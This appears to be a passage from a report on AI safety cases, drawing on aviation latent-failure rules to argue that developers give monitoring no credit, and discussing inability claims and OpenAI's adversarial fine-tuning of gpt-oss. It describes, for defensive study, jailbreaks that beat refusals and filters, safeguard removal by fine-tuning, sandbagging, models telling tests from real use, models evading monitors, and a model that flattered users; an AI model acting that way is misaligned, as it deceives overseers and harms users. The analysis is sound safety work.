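Aircraft designers rely heavily on backups. If a main pump fails, a second one takes over, so it takes two failures to lose the aircraft. But a backup that does nothing in normal flight can fail without the crew noticing, leaving the aircraft with one working pump when everyone believes it has two. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this a latent failure. It revised its rules because weak standards for such failures had contributed to accidents and other incidents. Until then, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), it could certify an airliner in which one latent failure plus one other failure would cause a catastrophe.

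The new rule took effect on 26 September 2024. A designer must eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, and otherwise keep the time for which they can stay hidden as short as possible. "Significant" means that the failure, combined with one or more others, could have hazardous or catastrophic results. If just two failures would cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the designer has to show three things:

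- Adding further protection is impractical.
- If one failure has already occurred unnoticed, the chance that any later failure completes the catastrophe is still remote, which by the FAA's definition means that it might happen several times in the life of a fleet but not to each aircraft.
- The probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with any one later failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

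Suppose the main and backup pumps each fail once in a million flight hours, and the backup fails silently. The chance that the backup has failed reaches 1 in 1,000 after about 1,000 hours. Mechanics have to check it at least that often to keep the chance of losing both pumps to about one in a billion per hour, the limit engineers conventionally set for a catastrophic failure. The designer must write any necessary checks into the aircraft's mandatory maintenance instructions.

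The FAA originally proposed the 1 in 1,000 limit for every significant latent failure that a designer could not practically eliminate. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even where four or five failures had to coincide before anything serious happened. The FAA agreed and kept the limit as a requirement only for the two-failure case. In other cases, the figure is now guidance on one way to comply.

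Garmin also won an exemption that is more useful for AI than the limit itself. A designer doesn't have to eliminate a latent failure or shorten its duration if the system still meets the requirements for catastrophic and hazardous outcomes assuming the failure has already happened. The FAA explains that this assumption sets the probability of the failure to 1, which means taking no credit for the chance that the part still works. The European rules don't contain this exemption, but the FAA expects the difference to matter little because a designer who uses the exemption is being conservative.

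This option is demanding because the rule also forbids a catastrophe that results from any single failure. If the backup pump is assumed to have failed already, losing the main pump must not bring the aircraft down, so the designer would need a third source of pressure. But the designer would no longer have to know how often the backup fails or persuade anyone that mechanics will find the fault in time.

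The 1 in 1,000 calculation works in aviation because airlines fly many copies of one design, mechanics can open a panel and look, and nobody may sell a new type until the regulator has certified it. Presuming that the failure has happened requires much less, since it doesn't depend on a failure rate or an inspection.

### What carries over to AI

Most of the rules from these industries carry over to AI at least in part, but most of the numbers don't. What carries over differs between a service that the developer runs and weights that anyone can download.

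| Rule | Developer's own service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rest safety on fixed properties, not on later action | Partly; the developer can still act, but the claim is stronger if it doesn't have to | Only for harms the model can't help with, even after users modify it |
| Allow no relaxation because recall is possible | Yes | Yes, and recall is impossible anyway |
| Count on a protection only for what regular tests would reveal | Yes, but the formula gives no reliable number | Nobody can test the copies, so the protection earns no credit |
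| Give no credit for a quick human response | Yes | Yes, and the developer can't respond even slowly |
| Suppose the hidden failure has already happened | Yes | Yes, for every safeguard at once |

Adversaries distort these estimates the most. The timing of a pressure rise doesn't depend on whether the valve has seized, but attackers look for a broken safeguard and tell each other when they find one. Suppose a filter is ineffective for 0.44% of the year, like the valve, and people make 10,000 harmful requests a year. If the requests arrive at random, about 44 get through. If word spreads and half of them arrive while the filter is ineffective, 5,000 get through, even though the filter's average reliability is the same.

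Adversaries also make it unsafe to assume that backups fail independently. Aircraft designers multiply the two pumps' failure probabilities because the pumps fail for unrelated reasons, and they have to look for common causes that would make this wrong. If a model's trained refusals and a separate filter each stop 99% of harmful requests and fail independently, 1 in 10,000 gets through. But an attacker searches for wording that defeats both. If every request that beats the refusals also beats the filter, 1 in 100 gets through and the filter adds nothing. A developer should therefore measure its safeguards together, against people trying to beat the combination.

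Even waste disposal, the closest parallel, offers little guidance on deliberate misuse. SSR-5's intrusion criteria cover people who disturb the waste inadvertently, and WIPP's hypothetical drillers don't know it is there. The IAEA covers theft and unauthorised access in separate security requirements. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it is more like a thief than an unwitting driller, so an assumption based on typical users would understate the risk.

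A repository's designers can calculate how quickly metal corrodes in a given kind of groundwater, and can check the answer against natural materials and ancient artefacts that have spent thousands of years in similar conditions. AI developers have no comparable theory. Nobody can derive from a model's parameters how it will respond to a prompt that no one has tried, so developers have to rely on tests, and some of the evidence stops applying with each new model. A jailbreak failure rate measured on last year's model can't be assumed to hold for this year's, as a valve's failure rate can for others of the same type. A developer therefore can't justify a claimed risk of 1 in 100,000 a year by imitating a repository's calculation. It can still copy the order of work, by fixing the acceptable level of risk first and then finding out whether the model meets it.

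Passive safety is a weaker argument for models that users can modify. Passive features earn credit in a waste repository because they are very hard to remove. Trained refusals are also built in and need no operator, but the owner of a downloaded copy can train them away. The developer can then rely only on the model lacking a dangerous capability. Even that is less permanent than a bed of salt, because users may be able to add some of what is missing through further training or better tools. An airline needs approval to make significant changes to a certified aircraft, but someone with a copy of a model's weights can change the model without asking anyone.

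The rules that transfer best to AI are those that don't depend on a probability. A developer can refuse to count on recalling a model, and can assume that a safeguard has already failed, without a theory of how models behave or an estimate of how many people are attacking them. The less the developer knows about either, the stronger the case for these rules. They will sometimes reject a model that would have been safe in use, just as the FAA's exemption may require a third pump when two would have lasted the life of the aircraft.

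The regulator's power to refuse is harder to replace. An operator that fails to convince the EPA can't lawfully go on burying waste at WIPP, and the FAA can keep an airliner on the ground, so the people who write those safety cases have to persuade someone with no commercial interest in the outcome. AI developers mostly judge their own arguments. A company that has spent a year and a lot of money on a model will be tempted to decide that a safeguard deserves some credit after all. It can guard against this by writing down, before testing begins, which measures will count and which results would stop the release, and by giving an outside reviewer access to both. This is weaker than a licence because the company can still overrule the reviewer, but it would have to do so knowingly.

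## Taking detection out of the argument

A developer that can't measure its detection probability can still find out how much its safety argument depends on detection. The developer assumes that detection fails completely, as reactor analysts assume ordinary pumps do, and checks which claims still hold. This check needs no field data, so the developer can do it before release, and an outside reviewer can do it from the written argument alone.

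### The procedure

1. List every claim that uses detection, and note whether detection serves there as evidence, as protection or as a trigger for revision. Many such claims never mention detection, so it helps to look for words like "identify", "respond", "update" and "no known cases". For instance, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's statement that its "safety cases and mitigations may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". That is a trigger, and it only works if monitoring finds something.
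2. Copy the list for each deployment channel. In every copy, set the detection probability to zero and the response time to infinity. Nobody responsible for the argument ever hears of an incident, and nobody patches, restricts or withdraws the model after release. Automatic filters stay on where the channel has them, because a filter can block a request without anyone hearing of it, but they stay as they were on release day.
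3. Mark each claim. It stands if its evidence is complete before release and doesn't depend on anything the developer would do later. It is weakened if only part of the evidence survives, in which case the developer has to recalculate. Otherwise it has fallen, and so has any claim that can't do without it.
4. Replace each fallen claim. A stronger pre-release claim is best where a test could settle the question. A conservative assumption suits a quantity that nobody can measure but experts can bound, such as the number of people attempting a given harm. If neither keeps the risk below the threshold, the developer should not open the channel.
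5. Apply the same settings to the revised argument, because a replacement can bring detection back in. A developer might replace "we will ban attackers" with "attackers are rare", and then support that with the small number of bans on its API.

### The misuse example without a response

The example safety case from Clymer and colleagues is a good test because its authors worked out the response in detail. They count a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a success (D), how long novices are willing to keep trying, and the chance p(t) that someone who spends time t succeeds. The yearly risk is

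R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) is the distribution of the time that novices invest. The integral is the average chance of success per attempt. The risk that the assistant adds is R with it minus R without it.

Safeguards reduce this risk by costing attackers time:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests that the novice gets answered, Q is the number a novice would make per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and would make five requests a day, which would take 20 days with an unprotected model. If the red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice will have the same chance of success on day 80 as they would have had on day 20 without safeguards, and most novices will have given up before day 80.

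The response protects this added time. When the safeguards collapse in the simulation, E drops to zero, and novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster rate. Risk passes the threshold after three months, so a one-month response is fast enough. Risk eventually levels off at a higher plateau.

With an infinite response time, the three months only postpone the problem. Risk reaches the higher plateau and stays there, and the risk that the assistant adds becomes that of the unprotected model:

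a × D × ∫ [p_unprotected(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

where p_none is the chance of success without any assistant. The developer would now have to show that this is below the threshold. It can't, because Clymer and colleagues start from the premise that the unprotected model is too dangerous to release.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Assume 100 attempts a year and a threshold of 0.1 additional successes a year.

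| Situation | Average chance of success | Successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.10 | – |
| Safeguards working | 0.15% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Safeguards defeated for good | 1% | 1.00 | 0.90 |

With working safeguards, the assistant adds half of what the threshold allows, but without them it adds nine times the allowed amount. The unprotected model would pass without a response only if it raised the average chance of success to no more than 0.2%.

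The verdicts on the individual claims depend on the channel:

| Claim | ZDR service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model can push risk past the threshold along only one pathway | Stands | Weakened: users can train the model further |
| The red team's results don't overstate the safeguards | Weakened: patching relies partly on what the filters catch | Fallen: users can run the model without the filters |
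| Bans cost attackers a known amount of time | Fallen | Fallen |
| The developer corrects the deployment within a month | Fallen | Fallen |
| Risk stays below the threshold for a month even if the safeguards collapse | Stands, but covers only that month | Weakened: a modified model may be more helpful than the one tested |
| The safeguards stay in place and effective | Weakened: they stay, but nobody improves them | Fallen |
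| The assistant doesn't raise risk above the threshold | Fallen | Fallen |

The developer still has its tests for dangerous capabilities, a representative set of harmful requests and a way of turning them into a risk estimate. It can set E to zero and see how far the unprotected model is from the threshold. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which worked on the example, describes two alternatives to relying on safeguards. A developer could argue that the model's capabilities pose no unacceptable risk even without safeguards, or it could help society withstand misuse, for instance by hardening critical infrastructure against cyber-attacks. In the formula, the first option requires a low p_unprotected, and the second reduces D or the chance of success.

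The verdict on the response is too harsh for the ZDR service, because the red team would keep finding jailbreaks even if nobody ever caught a customer misusing the model. The developer therefore has a reasonable case for restoring the one-month response, if it can show that it would act in time. With open weights, however, it could do nothing about existing copies.

### Arguments that depend on live indicators

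*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) deliberately relies on information from deployment. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, the approach links claims to live metrics, called safety performance indicators, so that developers can update the evidence as the model and its uses change. Lee and colleagues propose a similar pattern for systems that change often. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after an update, and the evidence includes indicators, incident trends, reruns of earlier tests and records of who approved the release.

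If no incidents are detected, the incident trend stays flat at zero however many occur, and any other indicator that depends on noticing harmful use is equally uninformative. The repeated tests and approval records remain informative because the developer produces them. The developer can therefore still revise the argument to reflect its own updates, but not new behaviour by users. With open weights, users also make their own changes, so the repeated tests may describe a model that they no longer run.

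A bigger danger is that the software treats missing data as favourable evidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses a notation that makes this mistake easy to see. It divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With the usual settings, if r observations satisfy an indicator and s violate it, belief is r/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2).

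Suppose a log contains 998 sessions and no violations. If the developer would have seen any violation, belief is 0.998 and uncertainty is 0.002. If the developer could not have seen one, the sessions don't count as observations, so r and belief are both zero and uncertainty is 1. An indicator for an unobserved channel should therefore show "unknown", never "satisfied".

### A one-way rule for field evidence

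A detected incident should lower confidence in a safety argument, but the absence of detected incidents should not raise it. Herd and colleagues note that qualitative methods of assessing safety arguments already work this way, since an indicator can either refute a claim or leave it unchanged. They prefer their own rule, which gradually raises confidence while no violations appear and cuts it immediately when one does. They demonstrated it on software that detects traffic cones in a simulated construction zone. The position of every cone is known in the simulation, so every missed cone is noticed. Their rule makes sense when every violation is noticed, which can't be guaranteed in an unobserved channel.

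When detection is poor, a lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence of safety, but a reported incident still counts against the safety argument, because incidents should be rare or impossible if the argument is right. Treating the two differently is therefore more than caution. Poor detection even makes a known incident more worrying. If the developer hears of one incident in twenty, a single report suggests that about twenty have occurred, although one case gives only a very rough estimate.

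An incident in one channel is also evidence against the safety argument for the others. A jailbreak that worked on the logged API will probably work on a customer-run copy of the same model. The developer should first check that the report is genuine, but the affected claims remain in doubt during the check. A lack of incidents on the logged API is weaker evidence about the other channels, since people who want to avoid notice have good reason to use those instead.

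Under this rule, the developer can still use detection to ban attackers, warn victims, and give its red team the new methods it discovers. It can also use detection to make its assumptions about unobserved use more severe, or to end its approval of a deployment early, but it can't use a lack of reports to extend that approval.

### Approval with an end date

If the absence of detected incidents isn't enough to renew a safety argument, the simplest alternative is for approval to expire on a fixed date unless the developer retests the model and it passes.

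*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools that requires the applicant to show that a tool's approval is still valid after a change. The paper contrasts this with AI governance documents, which stay valid indefinitely by default. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that a developer could state how long its argument holds (two years, for example) and which changes would require a new one.

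Any such period needs a justification. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers recommend asking every developer how long its safety case is valid and why. They are particularly concerned that a developer's ordinary work to improve its products can increase the capabilities the argument assumes the model lacks. They want the safety case to describe what behaviour would show that it no longer holds.

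The interval between rounds of tests should depend on how fast people get better at attacking the model and at drawing out its abilities. Suppose the red team needs h hours to defeat the safeguards at release, the risk becomes unacceptable once it needs only h₀ hours, and better methods halve the time every τ months. The argument holds for τ × log₂(h/h₀) months after release. With 90 hours at release, a limit of 30 hours and a halving time of six months, that is about 9.5 months. If a new round of tests takes two months, it has to start within about 7.5 months of release.

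These numbers are invented, but they show how much the halving time matters. After a year, the 90 hours would have shrunk to 22.5, so an annual review would come too late. After two years, fewer than six hours would remain. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, signatories to the code should assess risk at least every 12 months, and more often if there is concern about the adequacy of their safety framework. Twelve months is a sensible maximum for a hosted model, but a developer should check whether a shorter interval is needed.

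No standard halving time exists, but developers can estimate one by keeping an unchanged copy of an old model and attacking it with each new generation of methods. They should use the shorter end of the estimate, because a single new technique can undo a year of gradual change.

Some events should bring the next round of testing forward. AISI's reasons for testing again include new tools connected to a model, new agent frameworks (software that lets a model carry out longer tasks) and newly discovered ways round safeguards. All of these can be observed without monitoring users. Each round should also use the best tools available at the time, because repeating the original test would miss the improvements that make re-testing necessary. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than it will have in later use.

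### When the model cannot be recalled

An expiry date works only if the developer can act on it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that a hosted model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

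The developer can take down its official copy and publish a corrected one. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that people can still get the old version from other sites or keep it on their own machines, and that nobody can make them install an update. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) similarly concluded that the commitment to monitor models after release in what was then the EU's draft code of practice doesn't address the risks from weights that are already public.

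The remaining responses act on the world rather than on the model. The developer can warn likely targets, or tell software companies which weaknesses the model is good at finding so the companies can fix them. It can ask cloud companies to stop hosting the model, and it can decide not to release a more capable successor. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), defenders can also use open weights to build local protections and respond faster, but this lowers the overall risk only if the defences spread faster than the capabilities improve and reach attackers.

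Under the framework, the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how resilient society is at the time of release. A safety argument should also assess resilience at that time. A developer may count defences already in place, such as software companies' fixes for the flaws the model can find, but not defences it hopes others will build after release, because the argument would then depend again on a response nobody has promised to make.

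For open weights, the margin of safety therefore has to last as long as people use the model. In the example with a halving time of six months, 90 hours would shrink to about five minutes over five years. An old model matters less once better ones are freely available, but relying on this requires separate evidence about other developers' models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes everything a developer does before release more important.

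### Would developers stop monitoring?

Giving detection no credit could discourage developers from paying for it. Monitoring is expensive, customers often dislike it, and a safety team can more easily justify its budget if monitoring helps to get a model approved. Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring after release as already largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised, and they list how to encourage it among their open problems.

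The one-way rule makes this worse. A developer that monitors carefully may find an incident and lose its approval, while one that doesn't look has nothing to report. Neither gets credit for having no incidents to report, so the careless developer is more likely to keep its approval.

Expiry dates reduce this advantage because fresh tests can reveal a weakness whether or not the developer was monitoring. A regulator, or the company's own safety framework, can also make monitoring a condition of keeping a hosted channel open without counting it as evidence of safety. Developers also want to monitor so they can stop fraud and learn how their products fail. None of this fully removes the temptation not to monitor, which is strongest when a developer judges its own safety argument.

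### Partial credit for well-observed channels

The more serious objection is that the procedure ignores real protection. On a logged API, bans slow attackers down and a quick patch can stop a jailbreak from spreading. If the argument leaves out both, a developer may withhold a hosted model that would have been safe. The alternative is to give detection partial credit, separately for each channel and each harm.

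Let d be the probability of detection and s the chance that the developer then acts before the harm is complete. Crediting detection lowers the estimated risk to 1 − d × s of the original. If d is 0.9 and s is 0.8, 28% of the risk remains. If d is 0.2 and s is 0.5, 90% remains. Giving no credit therefore overstates the risk substantially in a well-observed channel but only slightly in a poorly observed one, where d and s are also the hardest to measure.

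To claim partial credit, a developer would need evidence of several things:

- *Detection.* The developer should have people commit planted misuse in the live channel while trying to avoid notice. If the monitors catch all of 29 independent attempts, the developer can be 95% confident that d is at least 0.9 for misuse of that kind, because a lower value would give less than a 5% chance of such a run.
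- *Speed.* Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before release. Such drills should measure the whole time from the first harmful request to the moment when access ends, and compare it with the time the harm takes. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that take very little time as an open problem, and s may be close to zero for them.
- *Control.* The developer must have the technical means and the contractual right to act in that channel without waiting for the customer.
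- *Displacement.* If a banned user can continue with the same model on a ZDR service, the ban has moved the risk instead of removing it. The developer has to add up the risk over all channels.

The evidence also goes out of date. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that monitoring can support a safety case, most strongly when adversarial tests regularly confirm that it works. It adds that the argument becomes much harder to maintain once models surpass people in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, because such models may find weaknesses in the systems that monitor them.

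Partial credit is the better position for a logged API if the developer has this evidence. It shouldn't be the default, because a developer can easily guess at the numbers and benefits from guessing high. A developer that claims credit should publish the result both with and without it. If the model passes only with the credit, the approval should apply to that channel alone and end if the monitoring lapses. Developers usually can't get the evidence for customer-run copies, and they can never get it for open weights, since nobody can plant misuse on a stranger's machine or cut off access to the model there. Where the evidence is unavailable, partial credit and no credit give the same result.

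## Showing before release that the model cannot do the harm

An inability claim is the simplest safety claim for a developer that can't observe how its model is used. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter who downloads it, what they ask it or whether anyone keeps a log. The claim doesn't depend on refusals, filters, bans or patches, so it holds even if the developer assumes it will never detect or respond to an incident. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes an inability argument as one that would hold even if the system tried to cause serious harm.

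The deployment channel determines which model the claim is about. On a ZDR service, the claim has to cover whatever customers can get out of the model with clever prompts, tools and any further training the service offers. With a customer-run copy or open weights, it has to cover every version that users could make from the model. The developer also can't assume that a novice's budget limits these changes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The claim therefore has to cover novices using a model that experts have modified.

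### From a harm scenario to a test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

The developer starts with harm scenarios, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer can't test every scenario, so it tests at least those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the model can't help with these, it is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others.

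Next, the developer states the capability that the scenario requires. Here, the model must not raise the non-expert to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer can't test this directly on a power station, so they choose proxy tests, which are safe tasks on which performance correlates with the real capability. For cyber-attacks these are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Goemans and colleagues use one set of challenges for finding weaknesses and another for exploiting them. The developer must then justify using these proxies, with experiments or expert judgement, because the model's failure on a challenge matters only if it predicts failure against a real target.

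The developer sets the threshold from human scores. Suppose non-experts with only a search engine solve 10% of the challenges and apprentices solve 40% (invented figures). Non-experts working with the model must then solve fewer than 40%, or fewer still if the developer wants a margin.

Finally, the developer runs the tests in every set-up that the scenario allows. In one, people work with the model. In another, the model attempts the tasks by itself as an agent, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than a person typing questions.

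Goemans and colleagues list ways each step can fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model happens to be bad at, and scoring skills separately may miss what the model can do when it combines them. The template also treats each claim as true or false, and they suggest that future versions assign probabilities. Probabilities matter a great deal when harm in the field would go unobserved, because no field record will reduce the doubt that remains at release. If the argument needs four claims (the right scenarios, representative tasks, a correct threshold and thorough testing) and the developer has a 5% doubt about each, the doubt about the conclusion could be as high as 20%.

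### Attacks that nobody has thought of

The template's branch for novel cyber-attacks fails in an unobserved channel. Goemans and colleagues distinguish these attacks, which resemble nothing seen before, from conventional ones, for which a developer can write tests. For novel attacks they rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. None of these helps if the probability of detection is zero, and they acknowledge part of this problem for open models.

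A developer could replace this branch with a test of the general skills that any serious attack would need, such as carrying out a long plan, recovering from mistakes and getting code to work on an unfamiliar system. A model that fails easy tests of these skills is unlikely to invent a new kind of attack and carry it out. The test doesn't cover harm that comes from quantity, though. A model without these skills could still write a million mediocre fraudulent emails. An inability claim should therefore name the harms it covers, and the developer needs a different argument for the rest.

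### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers get out of a model and the performance a determined user could get. Goemans and colleagues distinguish two causes. Testers may not try hard enough, or the model may deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

Trying hard means giving the model tools such as a web browser, wrapping it in software that helps it with long tasks, and fine-tuning it (training it further on relevant examples). Each of these can greatly improve results. Goemans and colleagues want testers to continue until no known method would predictably produce another large gain. Even then, some attackers may have better data or methods. A state could train the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities, and people who discover a better method have reasons to keep it secret.

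Fine-tuning is also the main check against sandbagging, since it should be hard for a model to keep hiding an ability while training rewards success. The check is incomplete because the training examples may be poorly suited to the model. The concern has become less hypothetical since 2024. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

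A user with a private copy can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2%, that chance is 22% for 12 attempts and 87% for 100. A hundred failed attacks would attract attention on a logged API, but nobody sees them on the user's own machine. Tests for unmonitored use should therefore allow many more attempts than a monitored user could make.

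### Choosing a margin

Goemans and colleagues' answer to the gap is a threshold low enough that some improvement after release would still leave the model short of the dangerous level. They don't say how low. The choice is easier to examine if the developer splits the margin into what a better-equipped user could do today and what later tools will add. Let m be the testers' score, g the extra that a better-equipped user could get now, r the yearly gain from new tools and T the dangerous score. The claim then holds for about

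(T − m − g) / r

years. If T is 40%, m is 15%, g is 8 points and r is 5 points a year, the claim lasts 3.4 years. If r turns out to be 10 points, it lasts 1.7 years.

These numbers are invented, but a developer can collect evidence for real ones. It can estimate g by paying a second team, with a larger budget and no knowledge of the first team's methods, to try to beat the first team's score. It can estimate r by retesting an old model with newer tools, as it would to estimate a halving time for safeguards. Both estimates will be rough, and scores don't rise in a straight line, so the developer should use the high end of each.

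No generally accepted method exists for estimating the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it remains unclear how to estimate rigorously what a model could do after realistic tampering. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted one. This is sensible, but the framework doesn't specify how much lower.

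### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the best-documented attempt to measure the worst case before an open-weight release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

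The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of harmful requests fell to nearly zero, and the model's general abilities stayed intact. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for cyber-attacks.

Wallace and colleagues compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The danger threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches this level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

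Most of the models' scores appear only in charts, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives expert scores for comparison:

| Biology test | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | The released model scored about 0 because it refused; the fine-tuned version beat the experts |
| Knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 63% (80th percentile) | Every model tested beat this, but none reached the 80% that experts scored by consensus |
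| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Every model tested beat this |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median) | Every model tested fell short |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Every model tested fell short |

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on specialist knowledge and below it on everything else. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports gpt-oss as 1.2 points behind on the specialist knowledge test, but the model card used the released version and Wallace and colleagues used a slightly earlier one. A difference of a point or two also means little when some of the margins of error are several points wide. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as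 well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Cyber training achieved much less. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the gain was within the margin of error and the model stayed 3 points below o3. In five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model scored 0% without hints. Other ways of improving performance added no more than 4 points.

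OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training, and the company released it. Wallace and colleagues also found that the model was only slightly ahead of other open models in biology. That finding concerns its marginal risk, which is a separate ground for release.

### How much the gpt-oss result proves

The study's main strength is that the testers were probably better equipped than nearly anyone who would download the model. They used OpenAI's own training methods, so the elicitation gap on release day was likely to be small for most attackers. The biology results also show that testing only the released model can be badly misleading, because it scored about zero on the long written questions but could be made to outperform experts.

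The argument that the model cannot do biological harm is narrower than its conclusion suggests. The model did well on tests of knowledge but poorly at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so the argument depends heavily on that weakness. OpenAI also notes that the model can't process images, which limits its use in a laboratory. One outside recommendation was to drop the test based on published protocols from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. That is a fair reason to keep it, but it also means that OpenAI had few other tests to rely on.

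Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It declined the recommendation about protocols. It also declined to apply stronger agent software to every test, because it expected little gain, and to run a further comparison with closed models to account for refusals.

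Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Their training data was fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Their agent software was simple. They also didn't give the model back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered from its original training data. Each of these limitations would make the measured score too low.

The cyber result is less secure than it looks. The model failed mostly because it managed its time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early. Better agent software might compensate for all of these without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues estimate that 367 attempts per challenge would raise the model's success rate on the professional set to 75%. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private, but that needing so many would probably deter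 someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

Even a score of zero in the simulated networks doesn't show that the model cannot succeed, because OpenAI ran only 30 trials of each test. By the same calculation as for a clean field record, 30 failures out of 30 give a 95% upper limit of about 10% on the chance of success per attempt. At that rate, another 30 attempts would almost certainly include a success. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials alone can't show that.

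The study places gpt-oss near o3 in biology, and o3 below the High threshold, but doesn't state how far below. The distance may have been short, since OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology. The result is good evidence that gpt-oss-120b was below the threshold in August 2025, but it doesn't show how long that would remain true as tools improved. OpenAI could find out by repeating the tests on the same weights.

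### Open-weight releases in 2026

To meet the standard of the gpt-oss study, the developer of a later release would have to train the model to cause the harm in question, using methods at least as good as a capable attacker's, compare the result with a fixed danger threshold, and publish the findings. A claim that a model cannot cause harm through an unobserved channel also needs a safety margin, which OpenAI left out.

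Few developers have done even the first part. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in a journal in March 2026, describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have reported tests of this kind before release. One obstacle is that fine-tuning a large model for several harms takes a lot of computing power.

The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI co-wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework calls worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight release, but it doesn't state whether anyone fine-tuned GLM-5.3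 for harm, and it gives no scores. Z.AI may have run such tests, but without the results, the staged release shows care about the process and can't support a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability. A reviewer should treat any other release the same way until its developer publishes comparable tests.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to make a model unable to do the harm by removing dangerous material from the training data before the model learns from it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier research that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

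In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Their filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training stage. In the milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final training stage and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

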